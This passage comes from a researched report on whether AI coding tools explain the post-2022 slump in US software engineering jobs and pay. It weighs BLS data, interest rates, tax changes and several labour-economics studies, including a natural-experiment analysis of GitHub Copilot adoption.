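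The next table shows developers' annual pay, converted to May 2025 dollars. A tenth of developers earn less than the 10th percentile, and a tenth earn more than the 90th. The 2023 percentiles are BLS figures taken from *Local Salary Info for Software Developers*, a page on the government-sponsored careers site My Next Move.

| | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
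| May 2022 | $78,400 | $140,000 | $146,200 | $217,900 |
| May 2023 | $81,400 | $139,800 | $146,000 | $220,500 |
| May 2025 | $82,500 | $136,000 | $148,100 | $214,700 |
| Change, 2023 to 2025 | +1.3% | −2.7% | +1.4% | −2.7% |

Real pay therefore fell slightly for the typical developer and for a developer at the 90th percentile. Developers' median hourly pay rose by 2.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, compared with 3.0 per cent for all occupations.

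Comparisons with 2021 are less reliable because BLS has since changed its method. Before May 2022, it sorted the wages that private employers reported into 12 bands, but it now uses the actual wage where it has one, according to its handbook, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. Bands are particularly crude for measuring very high pay because the top band has no upper limit. Mean pay for developers was $120,990 in May 2021, as reported in Staffing Industry Analysts' *Computer and information systems manager is highest paid STEM occupation*, or about $144,500 in May 2025 dollars. On these figures, the mean rose by 2.5 per cent in real terms over four years.

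The change weakens part of the argument that Daniel Lemire, a software performance expert, makes in *The data does not show mass unemployment*. Lemire (2026) notes that the 90th percentile of developers' pay has risen since 2021, and that developers were a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021. Some of the rise in the 90th percentile may come from the new method, and since 2023 it has not kept up with prices. He is right about the number of developers, since the United States had about 1.4 million in 2021. But most of the growth since then came before May 2023, and employment counts do not measure how many other people are looking for work.

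The two government surveys differ on programmers' pay as well as on how many there are. In the employer survey, programmers' median hourly pay rose from $47.94 in May 2023 to $48.26 in May 2025, but fell about 5 per cent after inflation. In the household survey, full-time programmers' median weekly earnings rose from $1,889 in 2023 to $2,043 in 2025, according to FRED, a gain of about 2 per cent after inflation.

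### Is pay rising at the top while jobs disappear below?

Since the start of 2021, advertised pay has risen by about 46 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 25 per cent in the least exposed, such as nursing and cleaning, according to Indeed Hiring Lab research reported by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. in September 2026 (Duprey, 2026). Prices rose by about 28 per cent between January 2021 and May 2026, so in real terms advertised pay grew by roughly 14 per cent in the most exposed occupations and fell by about 2 per cent in the least exposed.

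The article is about software, but the 46 per cent covers all highly exposed occupations. It also covers only advertised jobs, so changes in the mix of those jobs affect it. If a firm advertises a junior post at $80,000 and a senior one at $160,000, and then withdraws the junior advertisement, its average advertised pay rises from $120,000 to $160,000, though it has not raised anyone's pay. Indeed's economists estimated that highly exposed jobs have gained a pay premium of about 5.7 per cent since ChatGPT came out, but only 2.4 per cent once they allowed for seniority. More than half of the premium therefore reflects a shift towards senior jobs.

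The BLS figures support the claim that lower-paid software jobs are disappearing. The three categories that shrank were web developers, programmers and testers, whose median pay is between about $93,000 and $104,000, well below the $135,980 for software developers. Interface designers are an exception, since they earn about as much as testers but their numbers grew slightly. The loss of lower-paid jobs may also explain why pay at the 10th percentile rose faster than prices. When the lowest-paid people leave, the 10th percentile moves up even if nobody who stays gets a pay rise.

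There is less evidence of large pay rises at the top. Pay at the 90th percentile fell behind prices, so any large rises went to fewer than a tenth of developers. Between 2023 and 2025, mean pay rose by nearly $10,000 before adjusting for inflation, while pay at the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile rose by between $3,700 and $6,100. If the lower nine-tenths of developers gained about $5,000 each, the top tenth must have gained an average of about $55,000 to produce that rise in the mean. This is a rough calculation, and a change in which firms responded to the survey could account for part of the difference.

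BLS also leaves out many bonuses, and company shares make up much of senior engineers' pay at large technology firms, so its figures may miss some of the gains at the very top. The headline is only partly right because, although the lower-paid categories are shrinking, most of the remaining developers are earning slightly less after inflation than before.

Duprey also writes that displaced coders are finding work elsewhere, citing a national unemployment rate of only 4.1 per cent in August 2026. That rate is too broad a measure to show this. The five software categories make up about 1.4 per cent of American employees, so if one in ten of these workers lost their jobs and found no others, the national rate would rise by just over 0.1 percentage points.

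### Other countries

Between January 2025 and June 2026, software's share of all job postings was also recovering in most of the other large, developed economies that Indeed Hiring Lab compared. The exceptions were Germany, where it was still falling, and France. The rise was most consistent in English-speaking countries, which Indeed Hiring Lab suggests may have adopted coding agents earlier.

Software's share of job postings can rise while software vacancies fall. If all postings in a country fell by 20 per cent and software postings fell by 10 per cent, software's share would grow by an eighth. The comparison between countries is still evidence against the simplest version of the substitution argument, which would predict the weakest demand for engineers in the countries that use AI most. But it covers only a few countries over 18 months, and their economies differ in many other ways.

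### The main indicators

The table gives the latest figure for each indicator. All figures are for the United States except the openings at technology companies, which are worldwide, and the last row.

| Indicator | Source | Date | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers in work | BLS | May 2025 | 1.69 million, up 1.9% in two years | Slightly up |
| Programmers in work, employer survey | BLS | May 2025 | 92,230, down 23% in two years | Down |
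| Full-time programmers, household survey | FRED | 2025 | 352,000, up 8% in a year, 17% below 2022 | Partial recovery |
| Software postings | Indeed Hiring Lab | Mid-2026 | Up almost 15% since February 2025, 27.5% below February 2020 | Up from a low level |
| Engineering openings at technology companies | Rachitsky | November 2026 | Up 2.5% in a year, below March 2026 | Level |
| Software engineers hired | Rachitsky | Year to April 2026 | 113,000, against 239,000 in 2022 | Down |
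| Developers' median pay | BLS | May 2025 | $135,980, down 2.7% in two years after inflation | Down |
| Developers' mean pay | BLS | May 2025 | $148,100, up 1.4% in two years after inflation | Slightly up |
| Developers' pay at the 90th percentile | BLS | May 2025 | $214,670, down 2.7% in two years after inflation | Down |
| Advertised pay, occupations most exposed to AI | Duprey | September 2026 | Up 46% since early 2021, when prices rose about 28% | Up |
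| Software's share of postings in other large economies | Indeed Hiring Lab | June 2026 | Rising in most, but not in Germany or France | Mostly up |

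## How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

Vacancies for software engineers in the United States fell by more than half after early 2022, hiring halved, and employment grew far more slowly than before. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot, in November 2022. But that year interest rates also rose, a pandemic hiring boom ended, and a tax rule took effect that made engineers more expensive to employ. Economists have tried several ways to separate these causes, and their estimates of AI's share of the slowdown range from almost nothing to about four-fifths.

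### What else changed in 2022

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent by the middle of 2023. Higher rates hurt software firms because these firms pay engineers now for products that earn money later. A program that will earn $1 million in five years is worth $1 million today at an interest rate of zero, but only about $784,000 at 5 per cent. Start-ups suffer more than most because they pay their engineers with investors' money.

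The pandemic had also moved much of people's shopping, work and entertainment online, and software firms hired to keep up. Spending moved back when shops and offices reopened. Crane and Soto report that employment at software publishers grew 8.8 per cent a year before the pandemic, 10.4 per cent a year from February 2020 to October 2022, and hardly at all afterwards.

Over-hiring alone probably cannot explain such a long slump. Across the industries where more than a tenth of staff are coders, employment growth rose only from 3.8 to 4.7 per cent a year during the boom, and then employment fell by 1 per cent a year. The boom left these industries about 2 per cent larger than their old trend, an excess that the later slowdown would have erased in about six months. But the old trend may have been too fast to last. Crane and Soto found that industries that grew quickly before the pandemic generally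 slowed after it, and that the coder-heavy industries slowed about as much as that pattern predicts.

The tax rule is Section 174 of the US tax code. Before 2022, a start-up that earned $1 million in a year and spent all of it on engineers could deduct the whole $1 million and owed no tax on profits. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over five years, starting in the middle of the first, so it could deduct only $100,000 that year. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, it owed $189,000 in tax despite making no profit. It could claim the remaining deductions later, so the rule was hardest on growing firms with little cash. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States.

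Evidence on the rule's effect is limited. Crane and Soto cite one study in which the rule reduced firms' research spending, and another, covering more firms and years, in which firms' own research did not fall.

If interest rates or the tax rule were still the main cause, hiring should have recovered once they eased. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and vacancies for engineers rose in 2025. But American companies kept hiring fewer engineers each year until at least April 2026.

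SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, names remote work as another possible cause besides AI. People learn more slowly on the job when they work from home, which makes beginners less worth hiring.

### Comparing coders with their colleagues

Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to remove industry-wide effects and see what was left for coders. They used the O\*NET database, which rates the importance of programming to most occupations from 1 to 5, and counted occupations scoring above about 2.76 as coders. This includes programmers (4.75), database administrators (3.47) and web developers (2.78), but narrowly excludes managers of computer departments.

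Software developers make up more than a third of the group, but O\*NET has no programming score for them. Crane and Soto first estimated one from O\*NET's list of developers' tasks, but got only 2.28 because the list is mostly about designing software and meeting clients. They then found that many developers had described their duties in a census survey as some version of "write code", so they set the score at 4.

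Coder employment grew 4.9 per cent a year before November 2022 and about 1 per cent a year afterwards, according to the government's monthly household survey. That is a much steeper slowdown than the near-halving reported in some headlines.

To find out how much of this came from the industries that coders work in, Crane and Soto built a counterfactual, an estimate of how coder employment would have grown if coders had simply kept pace with their colleagues. Suppose that 40 per cent of coders work for software contractors and 60 per cent for banks. Over a year, the contractors' other staff shrink by 2 per cent and the banks' other staff grow by 3 per cent. The counterfactual growth of coders is then

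0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1 per cent.

If coder employment actually falls by 2 per cent, the remaining 3 points must come from something that affected coders but not their coworkers. Higher interest rates should not cause this difference if they make a bank cut coders and cashiers by the same proportion.

After November 2022, coders fell behind their counterfactual by an additional 3.2 percentage points a year. The raw slowdown was 3.9 points, so industry conditions explain only about 0.7 points, or a sixth. They explain much more in coder-heavy industries such as software publishing, where they account for 2.7 points of a 6.2-point raw slowdown.

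Crane and Soto tested the method on occupations whose history is well known. They found that bank tellers became a smaller share of a growing industry's workforce after cash machines arrived, and that sewing machine operators lost their jobs mostly because the whole textile industry shrank. They also applied the method to the jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent change after 2022.

Over three years, an extra 3 per cent a year on a base of 5.7 million coders comes to about 500,000 missing jobs. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as the number of jobs AI destroyed. Many of the people affected will have found other work, sometimes in occupations that now involve more coding. The estimate also leaves out any jobs AI creates elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

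The method also can't determine why coders fell behind. The Section 174 tax rule raised the cost of engineers in particular. If firms had hired too many engineers in 2021 but not too many accountants, the correction would look just like an effect of AI. Crane and Soto are somewhat reassured that coders also fell behind by about 3 points a year in industries that employ few of them, where the tax rule should have mattered less.

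The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, most results still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is unclear too. The gap between coders and the counterfactual widened clearly only in the middle of 2024, but a formal test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that the test detected the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

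### Did the trouble begin before AI could have caused it?

Several economists think the slump started too early for AI to have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to estimate the likelihood that workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups were claiming benefits. Computer and mathematical occupations are the group most exposed to AI. In the most exposed groups, this likelihood began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out.

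Frank and colleagues then tested whether interest rates could explain the rise in unemployment risk among exposed workers. Their model without interest rates showed a large rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When they added interest rates and let them affect exposed occupations more than others, the extra rise disappeared. They conclude that the release date is a poor dividing line for studies of AI and jobs. They do not choose between interest rates, over-hiring, Section 174 and changes in remote work as the cause.

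Their evidence is weaker for software engineers than for exposed workers in general. The "computer and mathematical" group includes many people who do not program. Unemployment claims also miss people who were never hired, and reduced hiring accounts for much of the slump in software. In a few states, including California and Washington, where many of the largest technology companies are based, unemployment risk in computer occupations did rise after ChatGPT's release.

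Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Looking for the Ladder*, using 238 million American job postings. They found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise. They argue that large firms could not have replaced staff so soon after ChatGPT appeared, because OpenAI did not offer a version with business-grade security until August 2023. They also show that exposed occupations are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which employ 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth and under 2 per cent of those in the least exposed fifth. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates are easy to check.

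*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the best-known evidence for AI's effect. It now estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed work. In response, Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that an ordinary hiring freeze can produce a gap like this. If an occupation had equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody joined or left for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, because everyone aged 25 would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would stay the same size, because younger colleagues would move up into it.

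Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that young workers' employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16 per cent relative to older workers and other industries. Similar relative falls of 15 to 18 per cent followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. In those recessions, however, exposed industries also cut older workers, whereas this time older workers' employment held up.

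The interest-rate explanation has problems. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They add that the data on rate sensitivity are coarse and do not separate young workers from old. A Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), also found that highly exposed industries are not unusually sensitive to interest-rate changes. It estimates that monetary policy accounts for at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment up to mid-2025.

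Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers exposed and not exposed to AI within the same firm, which controls for changes affecting the whole firm, and found that the gap between them became significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier falls, and they attribute the drop in young software developers to several factors.

### What a finding of "no effect" can exclude

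The studies so far infer AI's effect from occupations or industries that could be using it. A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), instead compares workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not, before and after November 2022. It surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software development, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours.

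Earnings and hours moved in the same way in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average difference of more than 2 per cent. Young workers' share of jobs in Denmark fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. The estimates rule out an extra fall of more than 0.33 points at those workplaces. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged AI, so AI use can account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the fall, or a little under a quarter.

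The comparison has limits, though. About 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers did nothing to promote AI, so the study compares heavier AI use with lighter use, not with none. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that a firm might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. If firms that had not yet adopted AI did this, the two groups would look more alike and the estimate would be too low. The estimates for software developers alone have wide margins of error. The data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code.

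In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen used American data to work out how large an effect on jobs could go undetected. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers spent between about 4 and 6 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, and reported saving between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their hours. If a firm with 1,000 employees saved 2 per cent of its hours and cut jobs to match, it would lose 20 people. A change that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment.

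Meng and Chen re-estimated two published comparisons between more and less exposed American occupations, neither of which had found a clear fall in employment. During the period covered by the first comparison, 100 hours of AI use saved workers about 36 hours, so employment would have fallen by about 36 hours if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts. The margin of error includes a loss of up to 39 hours. In the second comparison, the time saved was about 35 hours and the margin of error includes a loss of up to 45. Both results are therefore consistent with employers converting every saved hour into lost jobs, but also with a rise in employment. The calculation assumes that workers' use of AI rises in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure, which Meng and Chen could not confirm.

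The Danish study sets a tighter limit on job losses. Meng and Chen take the share of workers using chatbots to be about 35 percentage points higher at workplaces that encourage their use, and the time saved to be about 3 per cent of each user's hours. Encouraging workplaces therefore saved roughly 1 per cent more of their hours than other workplaces. The Danish data rule out a loss of young workers' jobs larger than about a third of 1 per cent of all jobs. So if only young workers lost jobs, and the extra users saved as much time as the rest, at most about a third of the saved time can have become job losses.

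Software engineers use AI far more than most workers, so its effect on them should be larger and easier to see. In the METR trial's follow-up, experienced developers took about 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI. If that saving applied to half of an engineer's work, it would save 9 per cent of her hours. Crane and Soto's extra 3 per cent a year adds up to a shortfall of about 9 per cent after three years. The match doesn't prove that AI caused the shortfall, since the share of work is a guess and METR's figure comes from late in the period, but it shows that the shortfall is not too large for AI to have caused.

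### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some employers say AI is the reason for their job cuts. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut roughly 4,000 of its more than 10,000 staff. He told staff in a memo that "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?* reports that Block's gross profit had risen by 24 per cent over the year, so the company was not in trouble. Its shares rose by 18 per cent the day after the announcement.

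The rise in the share price is a reason to be cautious about attributing the layoffs to AI. Investors usually see a layoff as a sign of weak sales or poor planning, but they may reward a firm for cutting staff because it has become more efficient. Executives therefore have a motive to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, which critics call "AI washing". Block was profitable enough to keep the staff, but that doesn't show that AI could do their work.

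Companies have been less willing to cite AI on official forms. Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms giving notice of mass layoffs whether technological innovation or automation was a cause. For most of the first year, no company ticked the box. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because a firm may not want to attract attention, or may have cut jobs for several reasons at once.

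Executives may also cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 and published the results in the Harvard Business Review. Three in five said their organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI, while only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Crane and Soto think this could be happening to coders. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a firm that expects to need fewer engineers next year may stop recruiting now, before AI has saved it any work.

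In an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, however, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities decided that white-collar work was easier to automate than they had thought, but they did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of work and more spending on training.

Announcements like Block's have become more common. In October 2026 Frank and colleagues noted that employers were citing AI in a growing share of announced job cuts, even though studies of firms that use AI mostly found little or no effect on hours and vacancies. But layoffs are a poor guide to AI's total effect on engineers. Even if all 4,000 people Block laid off had been coders, they would account for less than 1 per cent of the 500,000 missing jobs that Crane and Soto estimate. Most of those jobs are missing because firms did not create them or did not replace people who left, and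 firms do not announce such decisions.

### How much each method attributes to AI

| Study | What it measures | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Crane and Soto | Growth of US coder employment since November 2022, compared with colleagues in the same industries | Up to 3.2 points of a 3.9-point slowdown, or about 83%, if nothing else affected coders in particular |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | US job postings, to August 2025 | Little or none so far |
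| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment risk in exposed occupations, to October 2025 | Almost none after allowing for interest rates |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22 to 25, compared within the same firm, to October 2025 | Possibly most of a 16% relative fall, which became significant in 2024 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Young workers' share of jobs in Denmark, to December 2024 | At most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall, or about 23% |
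| Meng and Chen | US employment in more exposed occupations | Anything from a gain in jobs to a loss equal to all the time saved |

The percentages in the table are shares of different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Crane and Soto's estimate is the most relevant to software engineers because it is the only one that isolates programming-intensive work, but it is an upper limit.

The methods give more consistent results on the timing of AI's effect than on its size. Vacancies began to fall in early 2022, when AI could do little more than complete lines of code, so AI is very unlikely to have started the slump. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are much better explanations for 2022 and 2023. But coders fell clearly behind their colleagues in mid-2024, and young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell significantly behind others in the same firms that year, when those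 earlier shocks should have been fading. AI is therefore a stronger candidate for the weakness since 2024, although no study has measured its share.

Most of this evidence also predates the wide use of coding agents. Studies that date the start of AI to ChatGPT combine three years of chatbots and autocomplete with a few months of much more capable tools. A better test is to follow individual firms from the day they buy a particular coding tool. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) does this for GitHub Copilot and finds that hiring fell mainly for junior engineers in code-heavy roles.

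## What do firms do after they adopt AI coding tools?

Firms choose whether and when to buy AI coding tools, so a study that follows buyers from the day of purchase and compares them with non-buyers also reflects any other differences between the two groups.

### Early adopters were already growing

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research, shows that firms that bought GitHub Copilot were already growing faster than those that didn't. The paper covers 5,414 large firms, 3,368 of which had bought the business version of Copilot by June 2025. In the year to September 2022, before that version went on sale, the eventual buyers' workforces grew by 10.5 per cent and the other firms' by 5.4 per cent. If both groups had kept growing at those rates and Copilot had had no effect, the buyers would have pulled nearly 5 per cent further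 ahead in a year, and a simple comparison of the two groups would have wrongly attributed that gap to Copilot.

Comparing each firm with its own past can still mislead, as Raymond and Dillon show with two calculations. In the first, buying Copilot was associated with a 5 per cent fall in technical hiring and a 1.9 per cent rise in the number of software engineers. The second compared eventual buyers with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other firms, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10 per cent and their technical workforce grew by about 7 per cent. The same data could therefore be read as evidence that AI cuts jobs or that it creates them. The 2021 boom explains both results. Buyers hired faster than other firms during the boom, so their hiring had further to fall, but most of the people they had taken on were still there.

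Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) measured AI adoption at 21,559 US firms from card and bill payments. The heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by about 10 per cent after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12 per cent, while light spenders showed no clear change. These results should be read with caution because, as Kharazian and colleagues note, the adopters were already larger, more technical and growing faster.

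### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon used the timing of GitHub's contract reviews as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that divides similar subjects almost as a lottery would. All 5,414 firms in their study were already using GitHub's paid platform for large firms when Copilot's business version came out in January 2023. GitHub and each customer review their contract about once a year, with the customer's lawyers, security staff and buyers already involved. Buying a new AI tool at any other time means bringing those people together specially.

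Raymond and Dillon used the review dates that GitHub had on record in December 2022, a month before the launch. A firm with a review in February 2023 had its easiest chance to buy Copilot eight months before a firm with a review in October, and that timing should be unrelated to how many engineers either firm wanted. The study compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting. Revelio Labs supplied the data on hires, departures and staff, which it compiles from online professional profiles. "Technical" workers here are software engineers, application developers, and data, testing, infrastructure, systems, security and design engineers.

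A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for one. Among firms without Copilot, the share buying it each month held at about 4 per cent until the review, then jumped.

### Why 55 hires become 51 or 39

Twelve months after the review, technical hiring at reviewed firms was on average 7.6 per cent lower than at firms still waiting for one. The review changed the decision of only about one in five of the reviewed firms. The rest would have bought Copilot anyway or still had not bought it. If the review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the firms whose decision it changed must account for the whole difference, so their hiring must have fallen by several times the average.

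Percentage falls cannot simply be multiplied by five, since five times a 25 per cent fall would be more than everything. Raymond and Dillon therefore work in natural logarithms, in which a 7.6 per cent fall is −0.079. They did their main calculation with quarterly data, where the change in hiring was −0.073 (a 7.0 per cent fall) and the review raised adoption by 21.5 points:

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340, and e^(−0.340) = 0.71.

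Firms that adopted Copilot because of their review hired 29 per cent fewer technical workers in a quarter. The monthly data give −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.409, or about 34 per cent fewer.

The average firm had been hiring about 55 technical workers a quarter. The average drop across all reviewed firms was 7.6 per cent, which leaves 51 hires. The estimated drop for a firm that bought Copilot because of its review was 29 per cent, which leaves 39. The two estimates are consistent, because if 21.5 per cent of firms drop to 39 hires and the others stay at 55, the average is just under 52.

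The smaller figure is much more certain. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about half a per cent to one of 14 per cent, while the margin for the 29 per cent fall runs from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. In July 2026 slides for an earlier version of *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, the larger estimate was a fall of 36 per cent, and its margin of error excluded zero. Most of the change comes from the switch to quarterly data, since the comparable monthly figure is now 34 per cent.

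### Whom the firms stopped hiring

The table shows the changes in the fourth quarter after the review, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Outcome | All reviewed firms (%) | Firms that adopted because of the review (%) | Margin of error for those firms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −7 | −29 | −61 to +9 |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10 | −40 | −72 to +1 |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3 | −15 | −56 to +64 |
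| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5 | +24 | −22 to +122 |
| Technical staff leaving | +3 | +17 | −28 to +89 |

The fall of roughly 40 per cent for junior software engineers is the largest in the table, and its margin of error only just includes zero. To test whether the type of work or the workers' inexperience explained the fall, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each was coding. The estimates were 47 per cent for software engineering, 22 per cent for testing and 7 per cent for systems engineering. Hiring fell among junior staff in the four roles with the most coding, and neither coding content nor seniority alone predicted the fall. Junior hiring in those roles dropped by about 16 per cent relative to junior hiring in the other four technical roles, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.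 Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cuts the share of junior technical recruits who start in the coding-heavy roles from 72 to 52 per cent.

Raymond and Dillon describe hiring of experienced software engineers as unaffected, but the margin of error allows for a large fall or a large rise. In the third and fourth quarters after the review, the people hired for these jobs were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms also made about 13 per cent fewer outside hires for these jobs, with no clear change in the number they filled from within.

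The direction of this change is believable, but the size probably is not. The 1.3 years is an average over all reviewed firms. Dividing it by the share that adopted because of the review, as with hiring, would mean nearly seven extra years of experience at those firms, so chance has probably inflated the figure. About half of the profiles also lack the year of the degree.

### Fewer hires, but no visible job losses

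Raymond and Dillon found no clear increase in technical staff leaving the firms through resignations or layoffs, and no clear change in technical headcount. They can rule out a rise in departures of more than about 12 per cent across all reviewed firms, but not a much larger rise at the firms that adopted because of the review.

The cut in hiring was probably too small to show up in headcount within a year. The average firm in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6 per cent cut means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2 per cent of the technical workforce. The measured fall in headcount was 1.6 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change. With the same precision, the fall would have to reach about 3.5 per cent to be detectable, which would take roughly two years.

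Scaled up in the same way as hiring, the 1.6 per cent fall in headcount across all reviewed firms implies a fall of about 8 per cent at those that adopted because of the review. This estimate is rough, and its margin of error includes an increase, but the size is plausible. If autocomplete raises releases by about 10 per cent, as in the GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues, a firm that wants no more releases than before can manage with about 9 per cent fewer people. On that reading, firms used most of the first year's productivity gain to shrink their teams.

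Cheaper labour abroad does not seem to have replaced the missing recruits. Among the 4,509 firms with staff in India, technical hiring a year after the review was about 6 per cent lower there and 3 per cent lower in the firm's home country. But the estimate for India is very imprecise, with a margin from a 35 per cent fall to a 36 per cent rise, so hiring there could have shifted moderately in either direction.

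### Could something else have cut hiring?

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgets, when firms reset their hiring targets anyway. Raymond and Dillon tested this by treating each firm's review as if it had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale. Hiring was about 3 per cent lower two quarters after these imaginary reviews, compared with about 5 per cent lower two quarters after the real ones. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero or from the other. The test could follow firms for only two quarters, and the real effect became clear only towards the end of the first year, so the test is weak evidence against the budget explanation.

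Accountants provide a better test, because hiring of them should also have fallen if a general freeze on office jobs or a purchase of other AI tools had coincided with the reviews. It was 3.5 per cent higher after a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. The July slides show the same for financial analysts. Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers did not clearly fall either, which is evidence against a freeze across the whole technical department.

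Early reviews were more common among the largest customers because GitHub's sales staff had signed those accounts early in the year. The estimate for technical hiring hardly changed when the analysis allowed for separate hiring trends in large and small firms and in different industries. Advertised technical vacancies also fell by about 14 per cent, although the margin of error just includes zero. The time they stayed open did not clearly change, which suggests that the firms wanted fewer people and were not simply struggling to find them.

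The remaining weakness is the source of the data. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Raymond has had a Microsoft fellowship. Microsoft could gain from evidence that Copilot saves labour and lose from evidence that it shuts out young engineers. Either way, outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis without GitHub's private sales records.

### Copilot's share of the hiring slump

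Average technical hiring at these firms fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The similarity to the 55 and 39 in the earlier calculation is a coincidence. The drop of 16.1 hires a quarter from 2022 to 2024 is for all the firms together and includes every cause. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of it under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot per firm per quarter | Share of the fall (%) |
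|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the average effect of reaching a review | 1.7 | 10 |
| Only adopters that the review had swayed cut hiring | 3.1 | 19 |
| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those the review had swayed | 8.1 | 51 |

Other causes therefore account for between about half and nine-tenths of the fall. The first two rows leave out most or all of the effect on firms that would have bought Copilot without a review, so they are probably too low if those firms responded at all. The third is based on the untested assumption that keen early buyers reacted as strongly as firms that bought when a salesperson visited. None of the rows includes firms that hired less because their staff used other AI tools or because managers expected AI to improve.

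Hiring at firms that never bought Copilot also points to other causes. It fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of the workforce a month. Raymond and Dillon's design cannot separate the effects of interest rates, over-hiring and the tax rule.

### A study that found more hiring

Researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, seem to have found the opposite. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms that adopted Copilot were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month. Entry-level hiring drove the increase. New hires also listed about 5 per cent more non-programming skills, with no loss of coding skills.

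Amor's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills* describes a study of about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024, drawing on an interview with Mar Carpanelli of LinkedIn. The study compared firms that adopted AI coding tools with similar firms that had not. Adopters' chance of hiring a non-managerial entry-level engineer rose by 6.6 per cent.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Baird and colleagues measured whether a firm hired anyone, and Raymond and Dillon measured how many people it hired. Suppose a large firm hires 20 engineers every month, and a small firm hires one engineer in each of six months of the year. After both adopt Copilot, the large firm hires 14 a month and the small one hires one engineer in each of seven months. The average chance that a firm hires in a given month rises from 75 to 79 per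 cent, but total hires fall from 246 a year to 175, or by 29 per cent. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in whether firms hired any technical workers, but their margin of error is wide enough to include the rise that Baird and colleagues report.

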